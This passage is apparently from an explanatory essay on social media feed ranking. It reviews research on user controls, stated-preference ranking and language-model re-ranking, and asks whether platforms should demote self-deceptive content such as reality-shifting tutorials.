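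Kaplan and colleagues ran a similar audit of TikTok's button and tracked how the feed readapted after their accounts stopped pressing it. They warn that people may get different results, because the accounts were unusually persistent and had only one topic to avoid. The accounts also didn't replace that topic with a new interest. The button might work better for a girl who rejects shifting tutorials while watching a lot of football, because she gives TikTok something else to recommend. But it might work less well if she rejects three tutorials and then watches the fourth, which an audit account would do only if a researcher instructed it to.

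### Software that watches videos for you

A person who wants a different feed has to notice that it has drifted, remember that controls exist, and keep using them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that handles most of these tasks. The user writes down a subject and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". The extension sometimes asks whether the current video is the kind she meant, and it suggests new preferences based on what she does. For example, if she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may ask whether she wants to avoid such clips.

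YouTube has no setting for such wishes, so Compass imitates a user who acts on them. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender system processes this activity as ordinary engagement. If the feed is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos directly. It hides videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them.

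Fifteen people took part in the study for ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a simpler version without the prompts, and had to open a separate page and press a button whenever they wanted to steer the feed again.

| | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feed that users had asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
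| Times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Sense of control over the feed (rating) | 5.28 | 4.19 |

People with the simpler version pressed the button fewer than twice each on average, and one forgot the software was there. This is good evidence that controls work better when people don't have to remember them. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw, but both versions hid it the same way, so the study doesn't show whether hiding it helped.

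The study was very small, and the researchers recruited participants through personal connections at a university. They call their results suggestive. Compass users also said they scrolled more purposefully and spent their time better, but these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers did not ask whether participants' beliefs had changed.

A committed shifter could also use Compass to ask for more tutorials, and have it search for them while she slept.

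### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could build people's wishes into the ranking instead of leaving users to work around it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how this might change Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. They asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

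The tweets selected by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) than those in the chronological feed. Users very slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones.

The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the same 20 or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets were less partisan than Twitter's selection and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness.

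But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference might surround people with more of what they already believe. The researchers could mostly avoid this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of candidates might get different results. Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether it would have changed anyone's opinions or kept them on Twitter.

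### How the new score could reverse the order

Most people who propose such changes want to combine stated preferences with engagement, not replace it. A platform can't ask about every video, so it would have to predict the answers. One simple version, adapted from the scoring that Milli and colleagues used, would be:

new score = engagement score + w × (chance of "yes" − chance of "no")

Here "yes" means that the user would say she wants to see more videos like this one, and w is the weight the platform gives her answer. In the earlier invented example, a shifting tutorial had an engagement score of 1.24 and a sceptical explanation had 0.73. Suppose w is 2, and compare a girl who is only curious about shifting with one who is committed to it. For simplicity, each video has the same engagement score for both girls.

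| Viewer | Video | Chance of "yes" | Chance of "no" | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Tutorial | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Curious | Sceptical video | 0.45 | 0.15 | **1.33** |
| Committed | Tutorial | 0.80 | 0.05 | **2.74** |
| Committed | Sceptical video | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.27 |

The curious girl can't help watching tutorials, but says she would prefer to know what is going on. The sceptical video now comes first for her, as it would with any w above about 1. The committed shifter also gets more of what she says she wants, because the same change makes the tutorial's lead six times as large.

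Changing the weights on engagement may not be enough to do the same. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking favoured tended not to (−0.15). People's likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, while their replies fitted poorly, probably because people reply to argue. This suggests giving replies less weight. But in the invented example, removing comments from the formula entirely would still leave the tutorial ahead by 1.08 to 0.61, because people also finish, like and share it more often.

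### Surveys and later regret

Many platforms already survey a sample of users about particular items and train a model to predict how other users would answer. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report what people at several large platforms have learned from this. Several platforms reported that at least one such model's predictions correlated with whether people were still using the platform much later. Others did not, depending on the wording of the question and how the company measured retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this, and a correlation doesn't show that using the survey in the ranking made people stay.

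Other surveys ask about a whole session. In 2023, YouTube asked some users whether their homepage that day had too many "clickbait" videos. Such questions give people time to reconsider, but the answers are hard to use in a ranking. If someone regrets an evening of watching 120 videos, the company still doesn't know which ones she regrets.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a feed ranked by whether users regret videos weeks or months after watching them. Such a ranking could work for self-deceptive content where an immediate survey can't. A platform might ask people who watched many manifestation videos last spring whether they are glad they did, and use the answers to predict what this spring's viewers will say in the autumn. But those who still believe would probably say yes, and some of those who felt cheated would have left the app before being asked.

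### Re-ranking by a language model

Researchers can also change a feed by having a language model rate each post, so that users don't have to. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) tested this in online experiments with a fixed set of posts, and it reduced hostility between Democrats and Republicans (*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to real feeds on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*).

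A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged any post with at least four. For one group, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than a comparison group did. For another group, it added more flagged posts. The study, which 1,256 people completed, began with three days of unchanged feeds, followed by a week of altered ones.

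People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt about 2.5 points colder. The first group also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger version with 9,386 people. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension altered participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X using one of five new rankings. Two of the rankings promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third favoured political posts that both Democrats and Republicans would probably find valuable. A fourth added posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the last added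 news from 95 credible sources.

Together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one modest result could fairly easily have appeared by chance, but this one is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Experiences worsened most with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, perhaps because those rankings put posts from unfamiliar accounts in people's feeds.

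The most relevant result for self-deceptive content is that even the ranking that added news, which could make up as much as 15% of the feed, did not detectably improve people's knowledge of the news. If months of accurate posts don't teach people much about current events, a few sceptical explanations may have little effect on a committed shifter. However, the extension worked only on computers, and most people scroll on their phones, so participants may still have seen much of their usual feed.

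### Which tests measured beliefs?

Most of these tests measured what people saw or how they felt about it:

| Test | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Time on the app, subjects recommended and watched |
| Liu, Wu and Resnick | Recommendations to automated accounts; users' awareness of the buttons |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Recommendations to automated accounts |
| Barua and colleagues | Content seen, use of the controls, satisfaction |
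| Milli and colleagues | Content selected, wish to see it, feelings after each tweet |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Feelings about the other party, emotions, engagement |
| Stray and colleagues | Feelings about the parties, news knowledge, well-being, experiences, time on each platform |

Only the news knowledge test comes close to measuring whether people believe true things. None of the studies measured beliefs about luck, manifestation, shifting or the participants' own health. If a ranking showed people fewer tutorials, they would see a false claim fewer times, and the experiments on repetition suggest that they should then find it slightly less believable. But that is an inference from two sets of studies, and nobody has tested it directly.

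### Would platforms lose money?

Platforms earn money from advertising, so they have a reason to reject any ranking that makes people leave. The losses in these experiments were small. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers take the increase on X as a sign that some platforms could improve their feeds without losing engagement.

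The shorter experiment on X gave mixed evidence on whether less hostile feeds reduce engagement. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, so engagement probably fell slightly.

These results may not apply to a feed like TikTok's. The experiments mostly rearranged political posts, and the platforms still used watch time for everything else. Dropping watch time altogether could hurt a platform's business far more. A platform could probably show fewer manifestation videos to people who don't much want them without much harm to its business, but the few people who watch them for hours may be valuable customers.

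The bedtime reminders also show why it is risky to let a company choose only the reforms that pay for themselves. The campaign made people sleep less, but it was a success by the platform's usual measure.

### What about people who want to escape?

Many shifters say they do it because it's fun or relaxing. Someone who has spent all day looking after a sick parent may want to spend half an hour shifting to Hogwarts, and it would be presumptuous for TikTok to show them a lecture on the psychology of dissociation instead. People also watch plenty of other things, such as football, that don't make them better informed.

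One of the main attractions of ranking by stated preference is that it respects this wish. It could even serve the wish better than engagement ranking does, by giving her the half hour she wanted rather than two hours. A user could also ask for guided daydreams but no videos that claim to move her to another universe. Current software might struggle with this request because both kinds of video are about Hogwarts. Barua and colleagues say that Compass may not yet capture preferences about a video's intent or style.

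Some people want to believe that shifting is real as well as enjoy the daydream, and would enjoy it much less if they thought it was imaginary. Showing them fewer tutorials would reduce their enjoyment, at least in the short run. Since nobody has shown that shifting harms most people who practise it, that loss is a good reason not to interfere with adults who have chosen it.

### Who decides which beliefs are self-deceptive?

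A platform that demotes videos for being self-deceptive is judging what its users should believe. Giving a company that job is worrying because the company might use it to protect its advertisers or flatter a government.

A language model could avoid some of these judgements by looking at how a video treats evidence, the criterion that defines self-deceptive content. It might check whether the video blames every failure on the viewer's doubt, tells her to ignore contrary evidence or discourages her from seeing a doctor. The platform wouldn't have to decide whether other universes exist. But the test would also flag a preacher who says that unanswered prayers are a sign of weak faith. If the platform exempted religion, it would have to decide whether shifting, which some researchers treat as a spiritual practice, counts as religion.

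The model would also make mistakes. Suppose 1% of videos are self-deceptive, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 videos, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of every six creators it penalised would have done nothing wrong.

Moving a video down the feed is a milder penalty than deleting it. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers behind the re-ranking experiment on X, told Northeastern University that they had removed nothing because "there might be censorship concerns". But she also said that participants basically couldn't notice the re-ranking, and about three-quarters of them reported no effect on their experience. This is useful in an experiment but would be troubling in a permanent policy, because creators would find it harder to discover and contest a demotion than a deletion.

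No feed is neutral, as defenders of re-ranking can point out. TikTok already affects which claims people see by ranking videos on watch time, and nobody chose that measure to help people form true beliefs. But it doesn't follow that the company should start deliberately choosing which beliefs to promote. Ranking by watch time can push people towards many different false beliefs, but the company can't easily use it to push everyone towards one particular view.

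A better reply is to let users choose the rules. *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* (Piccardi, 2025) points to two research systems, Alexandria and Bonsai, that let people decide what principles their feeds should follow. Someone who keeps falling for tarot readings could switch on a filter that screens out videos promising good news to everyone who sees them. The platform would still have to write the filter, but it would apply only to people who asked for it. Limits on repetition, such as TikTok's attempts to space out similar videos, also don't require the platform to judge whether a claim is true, if they apply to every subject.

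Barua and colleagues suggest that a parent could use simulated viewing to help shape a child's feed. This might protect a twelve-year-old from someone selling shifting oil. But a parent could also use it to keep a sixteen-year-old from learning about another religion, and she might never know why those videos had disappeared.

### When the wish itself is self-deceived

If users have to turn on a filter for self-deceptive videos themselves, the people who would gain most from it are the least likely to do so, because they don't think they are deceiving themselves. A committed shifter, if surveyed, would say she wants to avoid sceptical videos. The Twitter study found something similar in politics, where ranking posts by users' stated preferences removed much of what the other side had to say.

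It might help to ask users "Would you want to know if most people who try this never succeed?" instead of "Do you want more videos like this?", which invites a shifter to protect her belief. She might answer the first question more openly, especially if she has been trying for months and is starting to wonder. People who deceive themselves often have suspicions, and a platform could let those suspicions influence what it recommends. No one has tested whether such questions would work, and some shifters would surely see the first one as an attack.

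A platform could instead act on what former shifters say they wish they had seen, which is evidence she doesn't have yet. But a feed that did this without telling her would be overruling her judgement with a prediction that she might change her mind. It would be fairer to show her the former shifters' accounts, say why they are there, and let her swipe past them, much as a doctor might mention that most patients regret a certain operation and then let the patient decide.
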